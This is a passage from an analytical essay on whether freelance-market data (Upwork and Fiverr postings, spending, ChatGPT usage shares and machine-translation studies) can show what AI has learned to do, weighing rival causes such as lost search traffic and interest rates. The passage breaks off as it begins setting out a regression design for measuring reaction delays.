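Unlike job postings, payments data can show whether a client who stopped hiring freelancers was paying for AI. But a payment to Upwork could be for a logo, a translation or a tax return, so even a perfect estimate of how much clients replaced freelancers with AI wouldn't show which tasks AI had learned to do.

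### What people ask ChatGPT and what they post on Upwork

Chin and colleagues have data on the tasks but can't see which clients were also using AI. They had a language model sort a sample of ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's work categories. After removing schoolwork and conversations that matched no category, they compared the remaining 36,896 with Upwork's postings.

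The main measure is *AI intensity*, a category's share of ChatGPT conversations in the second half of 2025 divided by its share of Upwork postings in the first half of 2023. For example, a category that makes up 6 percent of conversations and made up 2 percent of postings has an intensity of 3. An intensity above 1 means the category has a larger share of ChatGPT conversations than it had of Upwork postings.

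If people are using ChatGPT instead of freelancers, categories with high intensity should lose share of postings and those with low intensity should gain it. Of the 63 categories, 43 fit that pattern. Another 14 had low intensity but lost share, and six had high intensity but gained share.

If each category had an even chance of fitting by luck, 43 or more would fit only about three times in a thousand, so the relationship is probably real. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because related categories tend to rise and fall together and one category's share can grow only if the combined share of the others shrinks.

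Chin and colleagues divide by a category's share of postings in early 2023 to calculate both its intensity and its change in share. Suppose a category normally has 2 percent of postings and 1.5 percent of conversations, but its postings happened to dip to 1 percent in early 2023. Its intensity would be 1.5 instead of 0.75, and its return to normal would look like a doubling. The category would then seem popular in ChatGPT and in growing demand on Upwork, which is the opposite of substitution. Chance variation in the early 2023 share therefore tends to weaken the measured pattern, and the true fit may be a little better than 43 out of 63.

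The baseline also comes after ChatGPT's release. The posting studies found that writing jobs had already started to disappear by early 2023, so the comparison misses the first part of the decline.

Content writing still shows the pattern clearly. Its share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was about three times its share of Upwork postings two years earlier. Over those two years, content writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. Their share of all postings fell further the following year, from about 1.8 to 1.3 percent.

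Video and animation postings, by contrast, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace, and the category accounts for only about 1 percent of ChatGPT conversations. People can generate video with other tools, which the ChatGPT measure doesn't cover, so these figures don't show that AI can't make videos. Video production was one of the tasks that gained share among postings involving AI, so freelancers may be using AI to make videos that clients still don't want to make themselves.

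The same gap probably affects software. Web development made up less than half a percent of ChatGPT conversations, yet its share of job postings fell 2 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest drop of any category. The ChatGPT sample covers only individual consumer accounts, so a firm that built its website with a ChatGPT business account or another company's coding tool would not add to the measured intensity. Mobile development gained 2.3 points over the same period, the most of any category, so part of the drop in web development may reflect a shift from websites to apps.

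High intensity can be misleading too. Customer service and technical support made up 6.5 percent of conversations and 1.2 percent of postings, but the category's share of postings rose slightly. The sample includes personal conversations, and people who ask ChatGPT why their printer won't connect would not have hired a freelancer for that.

AI intensity is therefore a partial measure of adoption. The losses tend to occur where people use ChatGPT most, which strengthens the case that AI capability affects postings. But nobody has matched the people in the ChatGPT sample with Upwork's clients, so they may be different people. Chin and colleagues say the comparison can't show that ChatGPT use caused the changes.

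### Bigger projects with AI in them

Chin and colleagues also examined postings in which the client wants AI skills, requires an AI tool or needs someone to improve AI output. Fixed-price budgets on these postings are about 70 percent higher than on others, or about 52 percent higher after adjusting for the category of work and the month.

Most of that gap seems to come from the amount of work. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, while posted hourly rates were nearly the same after adjustment. Together, these differences would make an AI-related hourly job cost about 43 percent more. That is close to the 52 percent gap in fixed budgets, although hourly and fixed-budget contracts cover different jobs.

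Longer task lists don't explain the extra hours, since AI-related postings contain 3.35 distinct tasks on average and other postings 3.19. The postings differ more in how they combine tasks. Chin and colleagues called a pair of tasks within a posting uncommon if it appeared in fewer than 200 postings before the generative AI era. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4 percent of the pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4 percent in others. Nearly all the uncommon pairs joined two tasks that clients had often requested before, but seldom together.

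AI may let one freelancer do work that a client would once have split between two. If so, these bundles are evidence of capability that someone counting postings would miss or even misread, because one posting would replace two. But few companies wanted chatbots before, so a project to build one and connect it to a company's website would also combine tasks in a new way. Such a project is also bigger than the average web page repair in the same category, which could explain the larger budgets even if AI hasn't made anyone's project larger.

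AI-related work has also become less concentrated in a few tasks. Chin and colleagues measured this with the *effective number* of tasks, which is 1 divided by the sum of each task's squared share of the work. Two tasks with equal shares give 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while a 90/10 split gives about 1.2. For AI-related postings, the number rose from 14.6 in early 2023 to 21.2 in late 2025. Building chatbots and machine-learning models remained the largest task, but its share fell from 21.8 to 17.8 percent.

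Upwork and OpenAI both benefit from the idea that AI and freelancers work well together. Upwork has an app inside ChatGPT and a partnership with OpenAI on AI training, and OpenAI describes Upwork as a customer that uses OpenAI's models to catch fraudulent job posts and gives all its staff ChatGPT Enterprise. The opening summary of OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which announced the study, mentions larger budgets and new combinations of skills but no losses. The study's list of key findings says there is no "simple substitution pattern", although more than two-thirds of the categories fit one. Neither company had much reason to look for substitution, so that finding is easier to trust than the more cheerful ones.

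### Postings that ask for ChatGPT

Some clients say in their postings that they want both AI and a freelancer. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) collected 1.8 million Freelancer.com postings from January 2022 to April 2024 and searched them for the names of AI models and related terms. Of the postings published after ChatGPT's release, 16,277 (1.7 percent) mentioned generative AI, and only 135 told freelancers not to use it.

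The 1.7 percent figure is rough. The search terms included "CLIP", the name of an AI model, which could also match a request to edit a video clip if the search ignored capital letters. But postings don't show when a freelancer writes every article with ChatGPT without telling the client. The collection is probably incomplete too. It averages about 1,900 postings a day after ChatGPT's release, while the 1.1 million jobs that Galdin and Silbert report for fiscal 2024 come to about 3,000 a day.

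Zhu and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT's release added about 750 AI-related postings a day, which can't be right, because there were only about 29 such postings a day in total. They used difference-in-differences with all other postings as the comparison group. AI-related postings rose by about 14 a day while other postings fell by more than 700, and the estimate includes that fall as part of the gain. The parallel trends assumption makes little sense here, because a group with 15 postings a day can't lose 700. The believable result is that AI-related postings nearly doubled from a small base.

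The clients' requests are more informative. The researchers grouped the postings that mentioned ChatGPT by topic. Of the 2,922 that fitted a topic, 1,560 (53 percent) came from clients who wanted ChatGPT built into software. (The paper's percentages for this group are 49 in one place and 62 in another, and neither matches its counts.) Another 735 (25 percent) came from clients who wanted someone to use ChatGPT to produce things people used to make by hand, such as articles, social media posts and translations.

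The content jobs are better evidence of AI capability than the software jobs, which show only that clients wanted to offer AI to their own customers. A client who asks for blog posts written with ChatGPT has decided that its drafts are worth having, but still wants a person to produce and correct them. The average minimum budget for a software job was 3.8 times that for a content job, yet the typical content job drew 45 bids and the typical software job drew 23. Many freelancers evidently thought they could do the content work, as one would expect if ChatGPT did most of it.

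Clients who asked for ChatGPT kept hiring afterwards. Zhu and colleagues followed 603 of them who posted at least three jobs both before and after their first ChatGPT job. The typical client went from posting a job every 22 days to posting one every 15. This is weak evidence that AI creates work for freelancers, because the three-job rule excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT through a freelancer, learned to use it and never posted another job.

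Those missing clients may be the ones an evaluator most wants to find. Between 2023 and 2025, AI-generated writing's share of AI-related postings on Upwork fell, while video production's share rose. Clients may have first paid someone to write with ChatGPT and later done it themselves. If so, a posting that asks for AI help with a task could be an early sign that the task will soon leave the platform. The shares alone can't confirm this, because writing's share would also have fallen if the number of writing postings had held steady while other AI work grew.

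## What besides AI could have caused these changes?

Upwork and Fiverr both lost clients in 2026. Both companies blamed AI and changes to internet search, and Upwork also cited a weak labor market and its own decision to pursue larger clients. Any of these other factors could reduce postings or spending even if AI had not learned to do any new tasks.

### Two shrinking platforms

In the second quarter of 2026, Upwork's GSV fell 3.6 percent from a year earlier to $966.4 million, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Active clients fell 4 percent to 763,000, while spending per client rose 5 percent to $5,230. The decline in GSV was larger in the third quarter, when Upwork (2026) reported $914 million, about 10 percent below the $1.02 billion that Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives for the same quarter of 2025.

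Fiverr shrank faster. *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that active buyers fell by about a quarter to 2.4 million. Marketplace revenue fell 24.7 percent, while total revenue, which includes Fiverr's software for online shops, fell 15.8 percent.

| Change from a year earlier | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Upwork GSV | −3.6% | about −10% |
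| Upwork revenue | −2% | −8% |
| Upwork spending per client | +5% | +8% |
| Fiverr revenue | −10% | −15.8% |
| Fiverr active buyers | −21.9% | −25.8% |

(The other figures come from FinancialContent's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026) for Upwork's third-quarter revenue, CFi.CN's *Fiverr二季营收下滑10% AI冲击加速业务转型* (2026) for Fiverr's second-quarter revenue, and Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) for its second-quarter buyers.)

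Upwork's client figures cover twelve months, while its GSV covers three, so the two don't rise and fall at the same rate. Multiplying clients by spending per client gives GSV of about $3.99 billion for the twelve months through June. Replacing the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026 lowers it to about $3.88 billion. At the reported $5,418 per client, that implies about 717,000 clients at the end of September, or 46,000 fewer than three months earlier.

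Upwork also reported that GSV per contract rose 9 percent in the third quarter. If total GSV fell 10 percent, the number of contracts fell by about 18 percent. An evaluator who looked only at GSV would miss nearly half of that decline.

AI probably can't account for all of this, at least if Upwork's description of its business is right. The company had identified about 10 percent of its GSV as more exposed to automation, and its chief executive, Hayden Brown, blamed the second quarter's weakness on faster erosion in that part of the business. If everything else had held steady, the exposed work would have had to shrink by 36 percent in a year to produce the second-quarter fall, and practically all of it would have had to disappear to produce the third-quarter fall. Either AI was replacing work that Upwork had considered safe, or something else was also reducing demand.

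The executives' explanations don't establish what caused the changes. Upwork (2025) called a 2 percent rise in GSV a turning point and predicted faster growth in 2026. In July 2026, Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, attributed a slowdown in demand and traffic to developments in language models, according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). By October he was calling it "a funnel problem", meaning that too few potential buyers were reaching the site.

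### Lost search traffic

Many new clients find a freelance platform by searching Google for something like "logo designer". On its second-quarter call, Upwork (2026) said that Google's changes to search had reduced the number of new customers, and that the losses were accelerating even though Upwork's search rankings had improved. The losses were mainly in searches that don't name Upwork. Fiverr expects the problem to last into 2027.

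Freelance platforms' loss of search traffic makes AI look more capable than it is. AI causes some of this loss because people now ask assistants questions they used to ask Google, but an assistant that can explain how to hire a designer may still be bad at designing. Some of the loss also comes from AI replacing freelancers, since someone who makes a logo with AI never searches for a designer. An evaluator who adjusted for all of the lost traffic would therefore remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

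Comparing work exposed to AI with other work doesn't necessarily rule out other causes. Suppose new clients post 40 percent of translation jobs but only 20 percent of accounting jobs, because accounting clients tend to come back. If search changes cut new clients' postings by 30 percent in both fields, translation jobs fall by 12 percent and accounting jobs by 6 percent. Difference-in-differences would then show a relative fall of about 6 percent in translation, even if no client had used AI.

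The best test is to follow clients who were already using the platform before the search changes, since they don't need Google to find it. Neither company publishes data on these clients, but Stevens's payment records come close because they cover firms that were hiring freelancers in early 2022. Lost search traffic can't easily explain why those firms stopped hiring freelancers. But they were stopping no faster in early 2026 than before, while the platforms' own figures got worse in the following months. That would fit a shortage of new clients, although Stevens's records end before the steepest falls.

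Another test is to look at work that AI is unlikely to have taken. Fiverr's projects worth $1,000 or more were still growing in its two strongest categories, programming and design, but management said this growth slowed in the third quarter because of the search problem. If small jobs had been shrinking only because of AI, there would be no obvious reason for the large ones to slow at the same time.

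Data on how often people search would also help. If people search for "hire a translator" as often as before but click through to Upwork less, the platform is getting fewer clients from search engines. If they search less often, they may need fewer translators. Kaufman describes falling clicks across the web, which suggests the first explanation, but he gives no figures for how many people were searching.

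### Larger clients, higher fees and less marketing

Upwork says it favors quality over volume in its approach to small and medium-sized businesses. If it puts less effort into attracting clients with $50 jobs, postings for small jobs will fall. Small jobs are also the ones AI is most likely to do, so the effect of this strategy can look like automation in the data.

The strategy can also hide a decline. Business Plus, Upwork's service for larger clients of this kind, grew 132 percent in the year to the third quarter, from about $32 million to about $73 million, or 8 percent of GSV. Excluding Business Plus, GSV fell by about 15 percent, compared with 10 percent overall. Some of that 15 percent drop came from existing clients upgrading to Business Plus, since only 40 percent of its active clients had made their first Upwork purchase through it.

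An evaluator could separate the effect of AI from the effect of a change in which clients Upwork pursues by following the same clients over time, or by comparing jobs of the same type and size posted by small and large clients. AI should reduce even large companies' postings for short product descriptions, while a change in Upwork's client strategy should not.

Fees are another possible cause. Upwork's revenue was about 19.8 percent of GSV in the third quarter of 2025 and 20.3 percent a year later. Revenue includes subscriptions and staffing services, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that the fee on any job rose. A fee increase would lower the switching threshold and could also send clients to another site. Researchers can detect this by checking whether postings drop on the date a fee or rule changes, and whether they also drop on a platform that changed nothing.

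Both companies have also cut back. Fiverr announced in September 2025 that it would lay off about a third of its staff, and sales and marketing was among the areas where it saved most in the third quarter. Less marketing brings in fewer buyers for every kind of work. Upwork cut its workforce by 20 percent in May 2026, according to Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Lower marketing spending is a less convincing explanation for Upwork's decline, since the company planned to increase that spending by $5 million to $10 million in the second half of the year.

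### Clients who hire people elsewhere

A client who leaves Upwork may still be paying a human. They might hire a freelancer directly after a first job on the platform, use an agency or take on an employee. Postings then fall, and AI looks more capable than it is. Upwork's clients can't all have moved to Fiverr, since Fiverr shrank even faster, but comparing the two platforms can't identify clients who left both. To find them, an evaluator would need to survey former clients or look at their payments to contractors outside the platforms.

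Work can also disappear from public listings while staying on the platform. Since August 2026, clients have been able to search for Upwork freelancers from inside Claude or ChatGPT, and spending on work that started this way more than doubled in October. Another new service, Upwork Now, connects clients with freelancers who are already online. If either service lets clients hire without posting a job publicly, companies that count public job posts will record a drop that doesn't appear in Upwork's internal data.

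Upwork is also moving its largest clients to Lifted, where some of the workers are legally employees. GSV includes this spending and spending through any businesses Upwork buys, so it can stay level while freelance work shrinks. An evaluator should count marketplace contracts separately and leave out acquisitions.

### Labels that change

In the second quarter of 2026, Upwork reported that spending on AI-related jobs, which it defined as jobs stating an explicit need for AI, had grown 22 percent to about $330 million a year, or $82 million a quarter. In the third quarter, it reported that spending on "AI-skilled talent" had grown 55 percent to $112 million. The second figure appears to measure what freelancers with AI skills earn, possibly including from jobs that don't call for AI. If so, the increase of more than a third between the two quarters may come partly from the change in what was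 measured.

Ordinary categories have the same problem. If clients start writing "AI video" where they used to write "video editing", one category shrinks and the other grows, even if freelancers do exactly the same work. An evaluator could mistake the decline for substitution and the growth for new demand created by AI. To check whether the work itself changed, an evaluator can sort old and new postings by using the same classifier on their full descriptions, and publish the old and new measures side by side for at least one period.

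### Falling categories in a falling market

The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found that postings declined in 11 of 12 main categories, according to Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology site. Postings fell 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation. These declines seem like strong evidence of AI capability, especially for writing and translation.

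But in the first half of 2026, postings fell 19.1 percent across the whole market. Huxiu gives no such figure for 2025, and the meaning of the category declines depends heavily on it:

| Category | Raw fall in 2025 | Relative fall if the market fell 10% | Relative fall if the market fell 19% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing | 32% | 24% | 16% |
| IT and networking | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| Translation | 20% | 11% | 1% |

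If the whole market fell 19 percent in 2025, translation did no worse than average. That wouldn't prove that AI was bad at translation, because AI may have reduced the whole market too. Raw falls tend to include the effects of other causes, but measuring falls relative to the market can leave out part of AI's effect.

Vollna's figures for entry-level postings show the same contrast. These postings fell 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, from 106,485 to 75,268, but about 13 percent relative to the market. Their share of all postings had already dropped from nearly 15 percent in 2024 to under 9 percent in 2025.

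Beginner-level postings may have fallen because AI does the simplest work, but clients could also be labeling the same jobs differently. Clients choose the experience level when they post a job, and one who expects dozens of bids may ask for an experienced freelancer at the price a beginner used to charge. Tracking clients who repeatedly post the same sort of job would show whether they stopped posting it or only changed the experience level.

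### The pandemic boom and the slump of 2022–23

The pandemic could also explain some of the declines found in studies of ChatGPT's first year. Many businesses moved online during the pandemic and needed websites, product descriptions and advertisements. Some of that demand was bound to fade. If it had grown most in writing and web work, it would also fall most there, and a difference-in-differences estimate of ChatGPT's effect would include the extra fall.

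Data from before the pandemic would show whether the end of the pandemic boom could explain the drop in job posts. Suppose monthly writing posts rose from 100 in 2019 to 150 in 2021, then fell to 110 in 2023. That is a 27 percent drop in two years, but posts would still be above their 2019 level, so the end of the boom could explain it. If posts had fallen to 70 instead, the end of the boom couldn't explain the whole drop. The three large posting studies all begin in 2021, so they lack the data for this comparison.

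The effects of higher interest rates are harder to separate from those of ChatGPT because rates rose around the time it was released. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by the middle of 2023. Money for startups became scarcer, and technology companies cut staff. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. If startups post a large share of software jobs, those jobs would have fallen relative to audio or video work during this period even if ChatGPT had no effect.

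The bias can also go the other way. A company that has laid off its web team may hire freelancers instead, which would hide some substitution. Some of the laid-off staff may also start freelancing, which would raise the number of bids and push down prices. Higher interest rates also make building projects more expensive. That may have reduced demand for construction design, Qiao and colleagues' comparison group, and made web developers appear to gain.

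Comparing the same kind of job across clients in different industries could help show whether interest rates or ChatGPT caused the fall in coding jobs. If interest rates were the cause, technology startups should have cut back more than dentists and restaurants, whereas ChatGPT should have led all of them to cut back. Job postings rarely identify the client's industry, so this comparison would require a platform's internal records or payment data.

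Narrow categories provide some evidence even without those records. In Teutloff and colleagues' study, postings for "About Us" pages, a task well suited to chatbots, fell sharply. Interest rates might explain why companies bought less writing, but they less easily explain such a large drop in this category. This is one reason to trust the findings on writing more than those on coding.

### Comparison work that AI also changes

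AI can distort the comparison group. In the earlier example, exposed postings kept 70 percent of their previous level and comparison postings kept 90 percent, a relative fall of 22 percent. If the comparison group would have kept only 85 percent without new jobs created by AI, the correct estimate is 1 − 0.70/0.85, or about 18 percent.

AI can also reduce the comparison work. If that group would have kept 95 percent without AI, the correct estimate is 1 − 0.70/0.95, or about 26 percent. The same data can therefore give an estimate of 18, 22 or 26 percent, depending on how AI changed the comparison work, which researchers had assumed it did not affect.

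The existing studies may have this problem with data entry and graphic design. In the other direction, a client who saves money on writing might spend it on a video, which would raise postings in a video comparison group. An evaluator should repeat the analysis, leaving out a different comparison group each time, and report the range of results (such as Demirci and colleagues' 11 to 25 percent for software) instead of relying on one group's margin of error.

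No choice of group helps if AI affects all of them equally. If AI cut every category by 10 percent, difference-in-differences would find nothing.

### Proposals that no longer help clients choose

AI may also reduce hiring by making it harder to tell good freelancers from bad ones. Galdin and Silbert studied this using 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score each proposal on nine questions, including whether the freelancer had read the job details and understood the job's purpose.

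Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Clients had good reason to favor tailored proposals, because freelancers who wrote them had usually spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job. Once AI could write such proposals in seconds, clients gave them much less weight, and they no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the work.

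Meanwhile, applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and clients could learn less from each one. If some clients gave up and hired nobody, contracts would fall even if AI had done none of the coding.

The effect on hiring seems to have been small. The share of jobs that led to a hire fell to 97 percent of its earlier level. To isolate the effect of the proposals, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if clients could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, the hiring rate fell by only 1.5 percent and average wages fell by 5 percent.

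That hiring rate counts only posted jobs, so it would miss clients who had stopped posting in frustration. But postings in the sample fell by only about 4 percent, from about 1,440 a month before ChatGPT to about 1,390 afterwards. The sample excludes clients who never hired anyone, and they may have been the most easily discouraged. Even so, useless proposals seem a poor explanation for a 20 percent fall in postings.

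Prices are especially hard to use as an indicator of AI capability. In the simulation, wages fall by 5 percent solely because information is lost, with no change in how well AI can code. Actual winning bids fell by a similar amount, from $113 to $108, although other things could have caused that.

The simulation also suggests a different explanation for the losses of top freelancers. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19 percent less often without useful proposals, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Siddiq and Zhang's finding that strong freelancers' lead shrank on Upwork may therefore reflect clients' difficulty in telling freelancers apart, rather than AI helping weaker ones catch up. Data on jobs for which clients invite someone they have hired before would help to separate the two explanations, because those clients don't need a proposal to judge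 quality.

### AI work that freelancers don't report

Most of these causes make AI look more capable than it is, but freelancers' own use of AI usually has the opposite effect. If a client hires a translator and the translator uses ChatGPT for most of the job, the posting still counts as demand for human work.

Upwork's figures suggest that postings for AI-related jobs often don't mention AI. In a recent survey, nearly half of freelancers said their latest job was AI-related, but Upwork says that only 16 percent of the postings for those jobs mentioned AI. Taken literally, this means that about 48 of every 100 jobs were AI-related, and about 40 of those had postings that didn't mention AI. PYMNTS instead reports the 16 percent as a share of all postings, which would reduce the 40 to about 30. "AI-related" is also vague, since it could mean building a chatbot or using one to check spelling.

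Hours billed might show some of this hidden use. If AI does more of a standard job, such as translating a 1,000-word web page, freelancers on hourly contracts should bill fewer hours for it. The average for all jobs can't show this. Upwork's average hourly contract reached a record 100 hours in the second quarter of 2026, possibly only because short contracts had disappeared. Some freelancers may also keep billing the same hours even when the work takes less time, so an evaluator would do better to pay a sample of them to record how they did the work.

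### What the standard statistical checks can rule out

The usual check on earlier trends, a *pre-trend test*, is good at detecting large differences between exposed and comparison work, such as a pandemic boom that was already fading quickly in one group. But it can miss differences that develop slowly.

Slow trends matter because the studies compare long periods. Demirci and colleagues had about 17 months of data from before ChatGPT's release and eight from after, so the midpoints of the two periods are about a year apart. If exposed postings had already been falling by half a percent a month relative to other postings, that trend alone would produce a fall of about 6 percent.

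A *placebo date* test repeats the analysis with a false, earlier release date, and it should find no effect. Demirci and colleagues found a fall of about 7 percent this way. That could easily be chance, but a slow decline that began before the release would produce a fall of about the same size. If there was such a decline and it continued at the same pace, ChatGPT's own effect would be nearer 15 percent than 21. A placebo test can't detect anything that began at the same time as the real release, so it does little to rule out the technology layoffs of late 2022.

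A *synthetic control* replaces the ordinary comparison group with a weighted mix of categories, chosen because the mix followed the exposed category closely before the release. Here is a simple case in which half audio work and half legal work reproduces the earlier path of writing:

| Monthly postings | Early 2022 | Mid-2022 | Late 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Audio | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
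| Legal | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Half of each | 100 | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Writing | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 |

Writing postings were already falling, so a comparison with audio alone would overstate ChatGPT's effect. The mix of unaffected categories predicts 75 writing postings in mid-2023. The actual number was 60, so the estimated effect is a 20 percent reduction. This method handles slow trends better than an ordinary comparison group, but it needs many unaffected categories to choose from. Teutloff and colleagues had 45 that they considered unaffected, while Demirci and colleagues used only three in their main analysis.

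Several rival causes would pass all three checks. A comparison group that AI affects only after the release can look perfect beforehand. Layoffs that hit software clients in the month ChatGPT was released would not show up in earlier data. For 2026, lost search traffic is probably the hardest cause to rule out, because it worsened while AI models were improving and mainly affects new clients, who may also be the ones with small, simple jobs. No statistical adjustment to public posting counts can fully separate its effect from AI's, but a platform could do so by comparing new clients with established ones.

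## How soon does the market react to a new capability?

When AI causes a fall in postings, the fall comes some time after AI became able to do the work. A drop this month could be the effect of a model released last month or three years ago. Existing studies put rough limits on the delay in a few cases, but they don't give a figure that an evaluator could apply to the next model.

### From a working model to a published count

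Suppose a new model can write good product descriptions. The developer has to release it, and someone has to build it into a product that a shop owner can use. The shop owner then has to hear about the product, try it and come to trust it. If she already has a writer under contract, that contract has to end. She skips a job posting she would otherwise have made only after all these steps, and other people can see the change only once someone publishes the data.

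| Step | What could date it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do the task | Tests on saved versions of the model | Outsiders can't test it before release |
| The developer releases it | The announcement | Access may open in stages |
| A usable product appears | Product release notes | Many products may use one model |
| Clients hear of it | Searches and surveys | Freelancers search too |
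| Clients try it and trust it | Usage records and payments | Free use leaves no payment |
| Running contracts end | The platform's contract records | These are usually private |
| Clients post fewer jobs | Timestamps on postings | Other causes can reduce postings |
| The data come out | The publication date | The wait varies from days to years |

A new capability can take months to reach the market. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, so most clients couldn't use it for about seven months. The release date can also be ambiguous. Hui and colleagues start counting the effect of image generators about three months earlier than Demirci and colleagues do, so a reaction in October 2022 would be a six-month delay by the first date and a three-month delay by the second.

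Existing contracts delay changes in spending much more than changes in new job postings. Suppose twelve clients each keep a writer on a one-year contract, with one contract ending every month. If each client switches to AI when its contract ends, postings for new writers drop from one a month to zero immediately, while spending on writers falls by a twelfth of its original level each month and takes a year to reach zero. Any single client may take months to react, but postings respond quickly because some client's contract is always ending. In a call transcribed by Earnings Whispers, Upwork's Hayden Brown similarly treats job posts as a leading indicator and gross services volume (GSV) as a lagging one.

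Publication can delay the evidence by days or by a couple of years. Upwork published its hiring figures for August 1–25, 2025, on September 5. Teutloff and colleagues studied postings through September 2023, and their article came out in 2025.

### How quickly postings and spending fell

The 21 percent fall that Demirci and colleagues found came within eight months of ChatGPT's release, so at least some clients reacted sooner. Demirci called this only the market's early response in an interview for Marketplace's *Generative AI is impacting jobs across sectors, report finds*.

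An eight-month average doesn't show how quickly postings fell. They could have dropped by 21 percent in the first month and stayed there, which would suggest that the market had finished reacting. They could also have fallen by a little under 5 percentage points more each month. The decline would then have reached about 37 percent by the eighth month, and the market might have only begun to react.

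The evidence suggests that freelancers' losses grow gradually. Losses were still growing when Hui and colleagues' data ended, about five months after ChatGPT's release, as Brookings noted. Siddiq and Zhang's estimates, which cover a much longer period, imply that the loss of contracts in the most exposed work averaged about 6 percent until March 2025 and 9.6 percent in the following year. But AI also improved greatly over that time, so the growth could reflect clients slowly discovering ChatGPT or quickly adopting each better model.

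Company payments suggest a longer delay. The dollars that Ramp's customers spent on freelance marketplaces began to shrink only around the third quarter of 2024, at least 19 months after ChatGPT's release. These firms were often growing, which could have hidden earlier substitution, and some would still have been paying for contracts signed long before. Ramp also reports that the firms that had spent the most on freelancers moved to AI the fastest, but this doesn't show how long they took.

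According to MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Upwork's Brown said that from late February 2026 faster AI adoption was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 and below, and that automation was moving faster than the company had seen before. Larger contracts also slowed at about the same time, which she attributed to geopolitical instability and war. By August, PYMNTS reported, she was calling the erosion of Upwork's most exposed work a "pull forward", meaning that it had come sooner than the company expected.

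Brown's remarks suggest that part of the market reacted sooner than a well-informed company expected. The length of the delay is unclear because she didn't tie the change to a particular model. Clients may have taken a few weeks to respond to a tool from January, or most of a year to respond to one from the previous spring. Without seeing the original forecast, no one outside Upwork can tell whether "pull forward" means two months early or two years.

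### Two advances in machine translation

Translation is one of the few markets where reactions to two different AI systems can be compared. Google began moving Google Translate to neural machine translation in 2016, replacing a system that mostly pieced together translated phrases with a neural network that translated whole sentences. ChatGPT, released in 2022, could also follow instructions about tone, audience and style.

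In *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal studied both in the same large online labor market, using records of individual transactions from 2016–2017 and 2022–2023. They separated regular translation, such as turning a washing machine manual into Spanish, from *transcreation*, which means adapting a text to another culture. A transcreator might replace an English advertising pun with a joke that works in Mexico.

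Google introduced its new system for different languages at different times, so an earlier version of the study compared language pairs before and after they got the system. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, transactions for regular translation fell by 13 to 20 percent, while those for transcreation did not change. Translators earned less, but prices did not fall significantly. The working paper, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, reports fewer transactions both across the market and for individual translators, so the decline was not just work moving from some translators to others.

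That version had no freelance data on ChatGPT and relied instead on questions and answers in Stack Exchange forums. The published version adds that data and finds that ChatGPT reduced demand for both kinds of translation by similar amounts, and by substantially more than Google's system had.

This is some of the best evidence that freelance demand follows AI capability task by task. Google's new system got plenty of attention, and if clients had been reacting only to publicity about AI, demand for transcreation would probably have fallen too. It didn't fall until a tool arrived that could plausibly do the work. An evaluator watching in 2017 could have learned what machine translation was good for, but would have been wrong to conclude that creative translation was safe from AI in general. Yilmaz and colleagues make the same point about studies of earlier AI.

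ChatGPT's larger effect is harder to attribute to capability alone. By 2022, clients had had six years to get used to good machine translation, so the same improvement might have caused a bigger fall than it would have in 2016. ChatGPT also became available for every major language at once, which left no languages without it for comparison. The business slump of late 2022 could therefore have affected the ChatGPT estimate more than the earlier one.

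Both falls showed up in data covering only two years, so some clients must have reacted fairly quickly. Google put its new system inside a free product that people already used, so a client could benefit without hearing about it or learning anything new, whereas ChatGPT was a new product that clients had to find and learn to instruct. A delay measured for one would not reliably predict the other, even though the task is the same.

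### Why one release date isn't enough

Most of the freelance studies measure the effect of a single event, the release of ChatGPT. Because every task in the data shares that release date, researchers can't tell from timing alone whether a drop in postings is a delayed reaction to ChatGPT or a response to a later event. If postings for web development fell in late March 2023, for example, clients might have taken four months to react to ChatGPT or two weeks to react to GPT-4. The cause might also have been the failure on March 10 of Silicon Valley Bank, where many startups kept their money.

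More postings wouldn't solve this. A researcher with ten million postings instead of one million could measure the fall in March much more precisely, but would still have only one release to compare it with.

Comparing tasks doesn't help much either. If writing postings fell in January and coding postings in June, clients who buy code may have been slower to react. They could also have been just as quick, if chatbots were already good enough at short texts in January but became good enough at small coding jobs only with a later model. To measure a delay, a researcher needs to know when AI improved at each task, and needs those dates to differ.

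### A design that could measure the delay

Suppose an evaluator tests the leading AI products every month on a fixed set of jobs for each of 50 tasks. The score for a task is the percentage of its jobs that the best product completes acceptably. The evaluator also counts the postings for each task every month and then estimates this equation:

log P(k, t + h) = β(h) × ΔC(k, t) + a(k, h) + d(t, h) + error

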